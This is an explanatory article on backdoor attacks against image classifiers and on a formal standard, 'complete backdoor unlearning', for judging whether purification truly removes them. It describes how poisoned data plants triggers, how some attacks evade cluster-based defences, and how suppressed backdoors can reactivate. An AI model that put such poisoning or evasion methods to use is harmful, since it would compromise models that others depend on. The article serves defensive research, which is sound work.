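# Complete Backdoor Unlearning: What It Means for a Purified Model to Keep No Trace of a Backdoor

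## What is a backdoor, and what is purification meant to achieve?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the best-known early example, a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a particular sticker on them.

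Purification tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model without harming its performance on ordinary inputs. Researchers have published many purification methods, and they usually report success by showing that the trigger no longer works. This doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal standard for full removal, called complete backdoor unlearning. Roughly, the purified model should give exactly the same answers as a model that never learned the backdoor.

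### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training set holds 50,000 pictures. Suppose an attacker wants a model trained on them to classify every picture with a small white patch in the corner as "aeroplane". The attacker stamps the patch on 5,000 of the training pictures and changes their labels to "aeroplane". This tampering is called poisoning, and the altered share of the data, here 10%, is the poisoning ratio.

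Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues write the stamping as a formula:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the pixels inside the patch with the trigger pattern and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

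The victim then trains a model on all 50,000 pictures in the usual way, adjusting its parameters to shrink the gap between its answers and the labels. For the 45,000 untouched pictures, that means learning what cats and trucks look like. This knowledge doesn't help with the stamped pictures, because a stamped cat and a stamped truck now share a label and have only the patch in common. A patch detector that overrides everything else fits all of them. Gu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two networks side by side, one that classifies the content and one that detects the trigger, plus a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot add a second network to a design that the user has fixed, but training on poisoned data produces a single set of weights that does both jobs.

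An attacker can plant a backdoor with far fewer than 5,000 poisoned pictures. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned only 150 CIFAR-10 pictures with a BadNets patch, and the resulting model classified 99.9% of stamped test pictures as the target label. It classified 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, against 92.0% for the same kind of network trained without poisoning. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition and needed about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 to succeed more than 90% of the time.

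A difference of half a percentage point in accuracy is hard to notice, and the owner has no unpoisoned version of the model to compare with. The usual check on a held-out validation set does not reveal the backdoor either, because none of its images contain the trigger that activates the hidden rule.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. Write $h(x)$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the true label, $t$ for the target label and $g(x)$ for the triggered version of a picture. Then

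$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{\#\{(x,y): h(x)=y\}}{\#\{(x,y)\}},\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{(x,y): y\neq t,\; h(g(x))=t\}}{\#\{(x,y): y\neq t\}}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures, ten per class, and the backdoored model classifies 91 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 91%. To measure ASR, we stamp the patch on every picture and exclude the ten aeroplanes, since "aeroplane" is the correct answer for those. The model classifies 88 of the other 90 as aeroplanes, so its ASR is 88/90, or 97.8%. If the purified model classifies 88 of the 100 unstamped pictures correctly and 2 of the 90 stamped ones as aeroplanes, clean accuracy has fallen to 88% and ASR to 2.2%.

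The target class is excluded because a flawless model with no backdoor would otherwise score an ASR of 10% just by labelling the ten aeroplanes correctly. Even with the aeroplanes excluded, a clean model, meaning one that has learned the ordinary task and never the backdoor, will occasionally mistake a bird for an aeroplane, with or without the patch. An ASR of 2.2% may therefore be no worse than a clean model's.

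ASR also doesn't measure how the purified model labels the other 88 stamped pictures. The model might label them correctly or call the cats frogs, and the ASR would be 2.2% either way. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports the share of triggered pictures that get their true label back. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, a pruning defence cut the ASR to 0.04%, yet the model classified only 44.54% of the triggered pictures correctly, compared with 91.74% of ordinary pictures. The trigger was still causing errors, although it almost never produced the attacker's label.

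### What the defender has to work with

The typical defender has downloaded a trained model from a public platform such as Hugging Face and does not fully trust it. She can inspect and change its weights. She also holds a small set of pictures that she knows to be clean, often 5% of the size of the training set, which comes to 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. Studies of purification take this to be too little to train a good model from scratch. (With enough clean data she could simply throw the suspect model away.)

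The defender does not know the trigger. Wei and colleagues assume she does not know the target label either. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues first formulate their defence for a known target label, then extend it to an unknown one.

Retraining a backdoored model for another task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of U.S. street signs on Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced the new model's accuracy by 25% on average.

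Wei and colleagues state the defender's goal as minimising the error rate on clean pictures plus $\lambda$ times the ASR, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy she will give up for safety. She cannot compute the ASR because she does not have the trigger. Purification methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the ASR, and Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues sort these methods into three families.

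Trigger reconstruction methods such as NC and BTI-DBF search for a pattern that shifts the model's predictions towards one label. They use this pattern as an estimate of the real trigger and train the model to stop responding to it. How well this works depends on how closely the pattern matches the real trigger.

Pruning disables neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor. ANP, for example, finds them by perturbing the model's weights, while EP looks for neurons with unusual activation statistics. The defender then uses the clean pictures to recover lost accuracy. Pruning works badly when the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

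Adversarial unlearning methods, such as I-BAU and SAU, start from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes computed to make a model err. A triggered picture is a special case of these, so a defender can generate many such changes and train the model to resist them, hoping to cover the trigger too. This fails if the trigger lies outside the range of the search. On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, Wei and colleagues' method, SAU, did not remove one backdoor whose trigger altered pixels by more than the search allowed.

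### Ten triggers

A white patch is about the easiest trigger to defend against. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues test defences against ten attacks, using implementations from *BackdoorBench* (2024). *BackdoorBench* is a shared benchmark that reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence.

Several of the ten attacks hide the trigger from human eyes. Chen and colleagues blended a second image into the whole picture. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) introduced Refool, which imitates a reflection. *WaNet* (2021) bends the picture slightly and reports that people are poor at noticing the change. Two other attacks, ISSBA from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) and IAD from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), give every picture its own trigger, which undermines any search for a universal pattern.

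The attacks described so far require changing labels, so a person who looks through the data might notice a cat labelled as an aeroplane. Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving every label unchanged. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint signal only to pictures that already belonged to the target class. The model can recognise those pictures by their content, so it is less likely to rely on the signal, and the attacker has to alter more of them. In their digit-recognition tests, the attack weakened quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target class. *Narcissus* (2022) requires altering far fewer pictures, at most 0.05% of the training data, which is 25 pictures on CIFAR-10.

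Clean-label backdoors are also hard to purify. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues tested eight published defences against SIG, the striped version of the attack by Barni and colleagues, and six of them left the ASR above 70%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the features that carry the backdoor overlap with those the model needs for its normal task.

Qi and colleagues designed the last two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, to evade defences that look for clusters. Inside a backdoored network, poisoned and clean pictures of the target class tend to form two separate clusters, and some defences find the poisoned pictures by looking for the second cluster. The new attacks make the two groups harder to separate by giving some triggered pictures their correct labels and by training with varied triggers that are weaker than those used at test time. The strongest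 cluster-based filter they tried caught at least 96% of the poisoned pictures in six older attacks, but only 6.9% in one of the new attacks and none in the other.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small solid patch, such as a white block in a corner | Gu and colleagues |
| Blended | A second image laid faintly over the whole picture | Chen and colleagues |
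| WaNet | A slight, smooth warping of the whole picture | *WaNet* |
| Refool | A reflection, as if through glass | *Reflection Backdoor* |
| IAD | A different pattern for each picture, made by a generator network; it fails on any other picture | *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* |
| ISSBA | Invisible noise, different for each picture, that encodes a text string | *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* |
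| SIG | Faint stripes that follow a sine wave across the picture | Barni and colleagues |
| Narcissus | A pattern worked out from example pictures of the target class | *Narcissus* |
| Adaptive-Blend | A blended image cut into 16 pieces, half of them in each poisoned picture; the whole image at test time | Qi and colleagues |
| Adaptive-Patch | One of four see-through patches in each poisoned picture; two solid ones at test time | Qi and colleagues |

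### What a low ASR leaves open

Purification appears to have solved the problem of the plain BadNets patch. On CIFAR-10, the same eight defences reduced the ASR from 99.70% to between 0.20% and 6.14%. Most lost only a little clean accuracy, though the worst lost almost 13 percentage points.

A defence can reach such a figure in at least two ways. It may have dismantled the patch detector, or it may have left the detector more or less whole in the weights, with some small change elsewhere that stops it from affecting the output or from recognising this exact patch. The two models look the same on the ASR test. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Mingli Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) lists the same requirements for a clean model and a defended one. Each should give an ordinary picture the right label and a triggered picture any label except the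 target. A model whose backdoor is merely suppressed meets both requirements.

This matters in practice because suppressed backdoors can return. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min et al., 2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) of purified models rises again after a little further tuning. A low ASR shows only that one trigger no longer works on one version of the model, not why it stopped working.

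## What does the formal definition say?

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues compare the purified model with a clean model on both ordinary and triggered pictures. A suppressed backdoor should show up as a difference between the two models, even if the trigger no longer produces the target label. The definition's wording comes from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how models learn several tasks one after another.

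### Three tasks in a row

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Most work on it tries to prevent it. Zhu and colleagues want to use it, since a purified model should forget the backdoor and nothing else.

The formal definition requires consecutive tasks, so it divides a purified model's training into three. In the clean task, the model learns ordinary pictures with their correct labels. In the backdoor task, it learns to give triggered pictures the target label. The unlearning task is whatever further training the defender uses to purify it. The model is called the clean model after the first task, the backdoored model after the second, and the purified model after the third.

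In real poisoning, the victim trains on clean and poisoned pictures mixed together, so the network doesn't learn the two tasks in this order. Earlier work by Kaiyuan Zhang and others, on which Zhu and colleagues build, found that a network picks up the backdoor within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and learns the ordinary task more slowly. If anything, the backdoor comes first. Zhu and colleagues put it second because they consider the two tasks roughly orthogonal, meaning that learning one hardly disturbs the other, so the order shouldn't matter.

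They checked this with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. They trained one model on the usual mixture, and its ASR peaked within the first five epochs. A second model spent 20 epochs on all the poisoned pictures plus a tenth of the clean ones, then 80 epochs on all the clean pictures plus 1% of the poisoned ones. A third started with the clean pictures and only ten poisoned ones, then switched to all the poisoned pictures plus a tenth of the clean ones. All three ended with similar clean accuracy and ASR.

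This is reasonable support for the simple patch, but the patch is the easiest case. Zhu and colleagues say that the clean and backdoor tasks overlap for attacks such as Refool, SIG and Narcissus, and the order could well matter there. Similar accuracy and ASR are also weaker evidence than the equal outputs in the definition.

The definition doesn't depend much on the order of the tasks, though. It compares only the first and last models, which can be any clean model and any purified model. The three-task sequence matters more for the conditions that Zhu and colleagues derive for the unlearning task.

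### Drift and forgetting

The definition uses two quantities from *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020), by Doan and colleagues. Drift is the change in a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs between two stages of training. Write $f_c$ for the clean model, $f_b$ for the backdoored model and $f_u$ for the purified model. The drift from the clean model to the purified model on a picture $x$ is

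$$\delta_{c\to u}(x) = f_u(x) - f_c(x)$$

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. With ten classes, the drift on one picture is therefore a list of ten numbers, one per score.

Forgetting is the squared drift, added up over all the pictures in a set $X$:

$$\Delta_{c\to u}(X) = \sum_{x\in X} \lVert f_u(x) - f_c(x)\rVert^2$$

The double bars mean squaring each of the ten differences and adding the squares together. Squaring stops a rise in one score from cancelling a fall in another. The total is zero only if every score on every picture in the set is the same in both models.

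Doan and colleagues measure forgetting on test pictures from the earlier task. Zhu and colleagues apply the same formula to triggered pictures as well. "Forgetting" is an odd word for this, because the clean model never trained on triggered pictures and so had learned nothing about them that a later model could forget. On those pictures, the formula measures how far the purified model's behavior is from that of a model that never had the backdoor.

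### The two conditions

Let $X_c$ be the set of clean pictures and $X_b$ the set of triggered ones. An unlearning task achieves complete backdoor unlearning if

$$\Delta_{c\to u}(X_c) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{c\to u}(X_b) = 0$$

Since a sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, Zhu and colleagues can restate this without mentioning forgetting at all:

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X_c \text{ and every } x \text{ in } X_b$$

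Meeting both conditions with the same weights is difficult, though either would be easy to meet alone. A defender who does nothing nearly meets the first, because a backdoored model already behaves almost normally on clean pictures. If she had a clean model's outputs on the triggered pictures, she could meet the second by training only on those outputs, while wrecking the model's performance on everything else.

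The backdoored model doesn't appear in either condition, but it helps to show how the purified model gets to zero. The total drift is the sum of the drift that the backdoor caused and the drift that the unlearning caused:

$$f_u(x) - f_c(x) = \big[f_b(x) - f_c(x)\big] + \big[f_u(x) - f_b(x)\big]$$

Doan and colleagues point out that forgetting can be zero either because nothing drifted or because a later task undid the drift from an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues use both cases. The backdoor moved the scores on triggered pictures a long way, so unlearning has to move them back by exactly the same amount. They assume that the backdoor did not change the scores on clean pictures, so unlearning should leave those scores alone.

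That assumption is only approximately true. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was half a percentage point lower than the clean model's, so the two must have disagreed on at least one picture in 200. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since the models were trained separately. The first condition requires the purified model to match the clean model on ordinary pictures, so purification must also correct any outputs where the backdoored model differs, rather than just avoid further damage.

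The definition is also stricter than the summary in Zhu and colleagues' introduction, where the purified model's performance on the clean task need only be "comparable" to the clean model's. If two models each misclassify nine of the same 100 pictures, and no picture is misclassified by both, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 18 pictures, so they fail the definition.

### A triggered ship

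Suppose the target label is now "cat" and the only classes are cat, ship and plane. Someone stamps the trigger on a picture of a ship and shows it to five models. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Cat | Ship | Plane | Answer | Squared drift from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1 | 4 | 0 | Ship | 0 |
| Backdoored model | 6 | 1 | 0 | Cat | 34 |
| Purified model A | 1 | 4 | 0 | Ship | 0 |
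| Purified model B | 3.8 | 4 | 0 | Ship | 7.84 |
| Purified model C | 1 | 2 | 4 | Plane | 20 |

The backdoor raised the cat score by 5 and lowered the ship score by 3, which gives a squared drift of 25 + 9 = 34. In model A, unlearning lowered the cat score by 5 and raised the ship score by 3. The two drifts cancel, so model A meets the definition in this example.

Model B also answers "ship". An ASR test and a test for the correct label would both count this as a success for the defence. But unlearning removed only 2.2 of the 5 points that the backdoor had added to the cat score. The remaining 2.8 points give a squared drift of 2.8² = 7.84. Ship now leads cat by 0.2, compared with 3 in the clean model. If a later change to the weights raised the cat score by 0.3, model B would answer "cat" again, while the clean model would still answer "ship".

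Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, makes the difference easier to see. The clean model gives ship a probability of 94% and cat 5%, while Model B gives ship 54% and cat 45%. Both models still answer "ship", so a defender who looks only at the final answer can't see the difference.

### Why the standard is a clean model and not an ASR of zero

A completely purified model must match a clean model, even if that leaves its ASR above zero. Suppose a clean model mistakes two stamped birds for aeroplanes, the target label in the white-patch example. A completely purified model would make the same two errors. A purified model with an ASR of zero would label those two pictures differently from the clean model, so its purification would be incomplete.

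The second model makes fewer mistakes, but a model can reach an ASR of zero by learning never to answer "aeroplane" when it detects the patch. Such a model still contains a patch detector that affects its answers. A clean model has no special rule for the patch, whether to favour "aeroplane" or to rule it out.

The choice of standard matters more when the trigger resembles the target class. The Narcissus attack computes its trigger from example pictures of that class, so even a clean model might well assign the target label to some triggered pictures because of what it legitimately learned. Forcing the ASR to zero would then mean unlearning part of the ordinary task.

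By the same reasoning, the clean model's answer can differ from the true label. A clean model with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of ordinary pictures, and a trigger that covers or distorts part of the picture can add to its errors. The definition requires the purified model to make all the same errors. Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In a proof, they say that a clean model only "tends to" give a triggered picture its true label, but then write this as an equation that holds for every triggered picture.

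Their training objective differs from the definition for the same reason. They train the purified model to give altered pictures their true labels, because the defender has those labels but not the clean model. If this training worked perfectly, the purified model would be more accurate than the clean model on those pictures, and would fail the definition wherever the clean model was wrong. In practice, no defence comes close enough to perfect for this to matter, so true labels are a fair substitute.

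### Restoring the right label

Model C in the table no longer answers "cat", so its ASR on this picture is zero, but it calls the ship a plane. The definition rules this out, because the clean model answers "ship" and model C has a squared drift of 20. The most practical requirement that the definition adds to a low ASR is probably that a purified model must give the right answer wherever a clean model would have.

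*Burn* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that earlier defences concentrate on recovering the trigger pattern and fail to restore the correct labels of poisoned pictures, so the link between the trigger and the target label never fully disappears. The pruned model that Wei and colleagues tested fits this description, because it almost never gave the target label but still misclassified most triggered pictures. It was far from completely purified, unless the trigger would have misled a clean model about as often.

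An experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that the correct label is often still recoverable. For each of 1,000 poisoned pictures, they searched for the smallest change that would make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model change its answer. The new answer was usually the picture's correct label. For clean pictures, the new answers were spread evenly over the classes. The poisoned pictures also needed larger changes, about twice as large on average for the BadNets patch. A backdoored network apparently still processes what a poisoned picture shows, even though the trigger determines the answer.

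Their defence, Burn, uses this. It searches the training data for pictures that need unusually large changes, replaces their labels with the answers the changes produce, and fine-tunes the model on them. The defender here has the full training set, unlike the typical defender in the work of Zhu and colleagues. In a test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fine-tuning on about 30 poisoned pictures with restored labels was enough to neutralise the BadNets and Blended backdoors.

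"Neutralise" here means lowering the attack success rate (ASR). Su and colleagues evaluate Burn by ASR and clean accuracy, and neither measures how many triggered pictures got their correct label back. For triggered pictures, the defender's goals they set out also require only preventing the attacker's answer. They argue well for restoring labels, but they didn't measure whether their own method does it.

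### Scores or labels

The definition requires equal outputs, but Zhu and colleagues use "output" in more than one sense. When they introduce drift, they refer to the model's $K$-dimensional output, where $K$ is the number of classes, which seems to mean the list of scores. In their table of notation, they call the same space the label space. When they explain the definition, they write that the backdoored model's output on a triggered picture equals the target label, which treats the output as a single answer.

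Model B fails the definition if outputs are scores, with a squared drift of 7.84, but passes if outputs are labels, because it answers "ship" just as the clean model does. The label version is still stricter than requiring a low ASR, and model C fails it. But this version would also accept a model whose backdoor could be reactivated by a small change, the kind of superficial removal that Zhu and colleagues set out to exclude.

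Their mathematics also requires scores. They later write drift as the product of a gradient and a change in the weights, which makes sense for a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. Scores vary this way, while labels stay the same for a while and then jump. So scores are the better reading, and the passages about labels are best taken as a loose description of its consequences.

Even then, raw scores are not ideal. Suppose a purified model gives the ship (2, 5, 1), with each score 1 higher than in the clean model. Its squared drift is 3, yet the two models give identical probabilities for all three classes, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Comparing probabilities would avoid this problem and still catch model B, but Zhu and colleagues don't discuss the option.

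### Which pictures and which clean model

The second condition applies to $X_b$, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the poisoned dataset. Taken literally, $X_b$ is the set of pictures that the attacker put into the training data. This reading works well enough for a BadNets patch, although, as usual, the model may behave differently on new pictures.

The definition doesn't work for clean-label attacks such as SIG, because all the poisoned pictures belong to the target class. In the CIFAR-10 tests there are 1,250 of them, a quarter of that class. A clean model should give most of them the target label, as the backdoored model does. If outputs are labels, an unpurified backdoored model could therefore come close to meeting the definition. The harm appears only when someone puts SIG's stripes on a picture from another class, and the poisoned dataset contains no such pictures.

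Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch cause a related problem. The attacker trains with weak triggers and attacks with stronger ones, so a match on the poisoned training pictures doesn't cover the trigger used in the attack. The sensible fix is to let $X_b$ contain new pictures from every class, each with the trigger in the form the attacker would use after deployment. ASR tests already use something close to this, and Zhu and colleagues probably have it in mind, but their definition doesn't include it.

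The clean model is just as hard to define. In the three-task story, it is an earlier version of the purified model, so there is only one candidate. But a model trained on mixed data never had a clean stage, so a researcher who wants to run the comparison has to train a clean counterpart. She could use the 45,000 untouched CIFAR-10 pictures, or all 50,000 with the poisoned ones restored. With SIG, leaving out the poisoned pictures would remove a quarter of the target class's examples, so the two choices could give noticeably different models.

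Even with the data fixed, training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. Two clean models from two runs will not have identical scores. If one of them serves as the reference, the other has a squared drift above zero and fails the definition, although it has never seen a trigger. A standard that a perfectly clean model can fail needs some allowance for chance, for example by comparing the purified model's drift with the usual drift between clean models. (Definitions of unlearning based on retraining have to deal with the same randomness.)

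The defender cannot make the comparison because she has neither the trigger nor a clean model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that she does not know the clean model. In practice, the definition is a standard for researchers, who plant the backdoor themselves and can train as many clean models as they like.

### How close to zero

No real purification will bring the squared drift to exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues accept this and write about approximating complete unlearning, but they don't specify how small the drift must be for a model to count as close enough.

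The total squared drift would make a poor threshold on its own. It grows with the number of pictures, so it would at least need to be averaged. But an average can hide a serious failure, because 100 pictures with a squared drift of 7.84 each have the same average as one picture with 784 and 99 with none. Squared drift also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score in both models quadruples it without changing any answers.

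The size of the drift also doesn't show whether a model has moved towards the attacker's target label or away from it. Suppose another purified model gives the triggered ship the scores (1, 6.8, 0). The ship score is 2.8 too high, so the squared drift is 7.84, the same as model B's. Model B is close to answering "cat", but this model puts ship 5.8 points ahead of cat, which makes the picture harder to turn into a "cat" than it was in the clean model. Any workable tolerance would have to be stricter about drift towards the target label than about drift away from it.

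## What must an unlearning procedure do to reach it?

A purified model meets the definition if its outputs match the clean model's, regardless of how it was trained. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues also derive conditions for the training. Roughly, unlearning should reverse the change the backdoor made to the weights, without affecting how the model handles ordinary pictures. They state these conditions in two propositions and base a defence called BI-BAU on them. The derivation uses a simplified account of how networks learn, and several of its steps are assumptions that fit some backdoors better than others.

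### A network that changes in straight lines

The gradient of a score lists, for each weight, the rate at which the score rises as that weight increases. If the weights change slightly, we can predict the change in the score by multiplying each weight's change by its rate and adding up the results. The prediction gets worse for larger changes because the gradient changes as the weights move.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation ignores this problem and treats the gradients as fixed throughout training:

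$$f(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\theta_0$ for their values before training, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ for the gradient on picture $x$ at the start. Write $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ for the weights of the clean, backdoored and purified models. The drift between two models is then the gradient times the difference in their weights:

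$$f_u(x)-f_c(x)=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_c)$$

Suppose a toy network has two weights and outputs a single score, for "cat". An ordinary picture of a ship has the gradient (1, 0), so only the first weight affects its cat score. The same picture stamped with a patch has the gradient (1, 1), so both weights affect its score. If the backdoor raises the second weight by 5, the stamped ship's cat score rises by 5 and the ordinary ship's stays the same.

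*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* cites a proof that very wide networks train in this linear way. Real networks have limited width, and Zhu and colleagues don't test whether the gradients stay fixed in the ones they use. They may not stay fixed. With fixed gradients, training can only reweight features the network had at its random start, but a backdoored network is usually thought to build a patch detector as it learns. The approximation is useful for working out what unlearning might need to do, but results derived from it still need testing on real networks.

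### When one task overwrites another

Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradients of the pictures in the training set. In the toy network, training on ordinary ships changes only the first weight, so the second weight, which carries the backdoor, stays the same. More generally, if the gradients of two tasks are at right angles, training on one leaves the outputs on the other unchanged.

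Doan and colleagues turn this into a limit on forgetting. With a single later task, it is

$$\Delta \le \sigma^2\cos^2\!\varphi\;\lVert M\tilde y\rVert^2$$

The angle $\varphi$ is the smallest angle between the spaces that the two tasks' gradients span, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the old task's outputs respond to the weights. The residual $\tilde y$ is the gap between the new task's labels and what the model already outputs, and $M$ rescales that gap. Forgetting is therefore impossible if the two spaces are at right angles ($\cos\varphi=0$) or if the model already outputs the new task's labels.

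Zhu and colleagues want the model to forget only the backdoor, so the unlearning task should overlap with the backdoor as much as possible and with the clean task as little as possible. The formula gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so a large overlap allows forgetting but doesn't guarantee it.

The same reasoning suggests why further training on clean pictures is a weak defence. The backdoored model already classifies these pictures well, so the residual is small, and their gradients hardly overlap with the backdoor's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning for 10 epochs, then on clean pictures alone for another 100, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%.

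### Deriving Proposition 1

Zhu and colleagues begin with clean pictures and again split the drift into an unlearning part and a backdoor part:

$$\Delta_{c\to u}(X_c)=\sum_{x\in X_c}\big\lVert [f_u(x)-f_b(x)]+[f_b(x)-f_c(x)]\big\rVert^2$$

This step needs no assumption, because the $f_b$ terms cancel. Next they replace each difference in outputs with a gradient times a change in weights:

$$\Delta_{c\to u}(X_c)=\sum_{x\in X_c}\big\lVert \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_b)+\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big\rVert^2$$

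This line assumes the NTK approximation. The following one assumes that the backdoor and the clean task are orthogonal:

$$\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c)=0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X_c$$

In words, planting the backdoor changed no score on any clean picture. Zhu and colleagues don't derive this. If it holds, only the unlearning part of the drift remains, so that part must be zero on every clean picture:

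$$\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_b)=0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X_c$$

So unlearning may change the weights only in ways that don't affect the scores on clean pictures.

Proposition 1 states the condition differently. For every picture $x_u$ in the unlearning task, it requires

$$\nabla f_0(x_u)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

Zhu and colleagues reach this condition by treating each change in weights as an approximate gradient direction for its task, then swapping the roles of the two tasks. This is a further assumption. Under the NTK approximation, the new condition means that learning the clean task never changed the scores on $x_u$. The clean model would then give $x_u$ the same scores as the untrained network, and could label it correctly only by luck. But Proposition 2 requires the clean model to label it correctly. The two propositions therefore conflict if taken literally,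 so it is better to keep the earlier form of the condition.

For triggered pictures, the same split and the same NTK approximation give

$$\nabla f_0(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X_b$$

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two changes in weights cancel completely:

$$\theta_u-\theta_b=-(\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

This claims more than the previous line shows, since different weights can produce the same outputs on a limited set of pictures. Treating weight changes as gradients once more, they arrive at the other half of Proposition 1, that the gradient of every unlearning picture should be parallel to the backdoor's change in the weights:

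$$\nabla f_0(x_u)\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

They add that unlearning should be "antagonistic" to the backdoor, meaning that it moves the weights along the same line in the opposite direction.

In the toy network, this means lowering the second weight by 5. The stamped ship's cat score falls by 5, back to its clean value, and the ordinary ship's score doesn't change. Lowering the first weight by 5 would also fix the stamped ship's score, but it would lower the ordinary ship's cat score by 5 too.

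The toy network also shows that the parallel condition is too strict for individual pictures. The stamped ship's gradient, (1, 1), isn't parallel to the backdoor's change, (0, 5). If the defender trained on the stamped ship alone, both weights would fall by 2.5 and the ordinary ship's score would change. If she trained on both ships and required the ordinary one to keep its score, only the second weight would fall, by 5, exactly as she wants. The condition makes more sense for the total change in the weights than for each picture's gradient. A defender can satisfy it by combining trigger-like pictures with ordinary ones.

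### What the unlearning pictures should look like

Proposition 2 applies this to adversarial unlearning, in which the defender alters clean pictures and trains the model to label them correctly anyway. Let $\tilde x$ be an altered picture whose true label is $y$. It should meet two conditions:

$$\text{the clean model answers } y,\qquad \text{the backdoored model answers } t$$

where $t$ is the target label. A picture with the real trigger on it normally meets both. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so she has to find other changes that have the same effect.

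The proof relies on the fact that the gradient for any layer's weights contains that layer's input activations as a factor. Zhu and colleagues argue that if an unlearning picture and a triggered picture have parallel gradients, the network's activations on them should be aligned too, and both models should give the two pictures the same answers. This is plausible but not a strict deduction, because parallel activations can differ in strength, and a weaker signal may not set off the backdoor. The proof also compares every unlearning picture with every triggered one, which would require triggered pictures of cats and trucks to have the same true label. It makes sense only if we compare each unlearning picture with a triggered version of the original it was made from.

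The residual in the formula by Doan and colleagues supports the same conclusion more simply. If the backdoored model already labels an altered picture correctly, training on that picture barely changes the model. If the clean model would label it incorrectly, training on the true label pulls the purified model away from the clean one. The useful pictures are those that the backdoored model gets wrong and the clean model gets right, and the backdoor should be the cause of the error.

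### Does the order of the tasks matter?

The derivation treats the backdoor as a change to a finished clean model, although a model trained on poisoned data normally learns the clean and backdoor tasks at the same time. To support this treatment, Zhu and colleagues rely on the BadNets test, in which three training orders produced similar clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). But neither of the runs with separate stages kept the two tasks fully apart.

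Zhu and colleagues also included a few pictures from the other task in every stage, because both tasks use the network's final layer, which makes complete separation impractical. They say so few samples couldn't produce high performance by themselves.

Replaying a few old examples is a standard way to prevent forgetting. The test was meant to show that learning one task doesn't disturb the other, but the extra pictures may have prevented that disturbance. In the run that began with the backdoor, about 50 poisoned pictures stayed in the clean stage. Repeating them for 80 epochs might well preserve a backdoor, since Qi and colleagues planted one with 150. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison run without the extra pictures.

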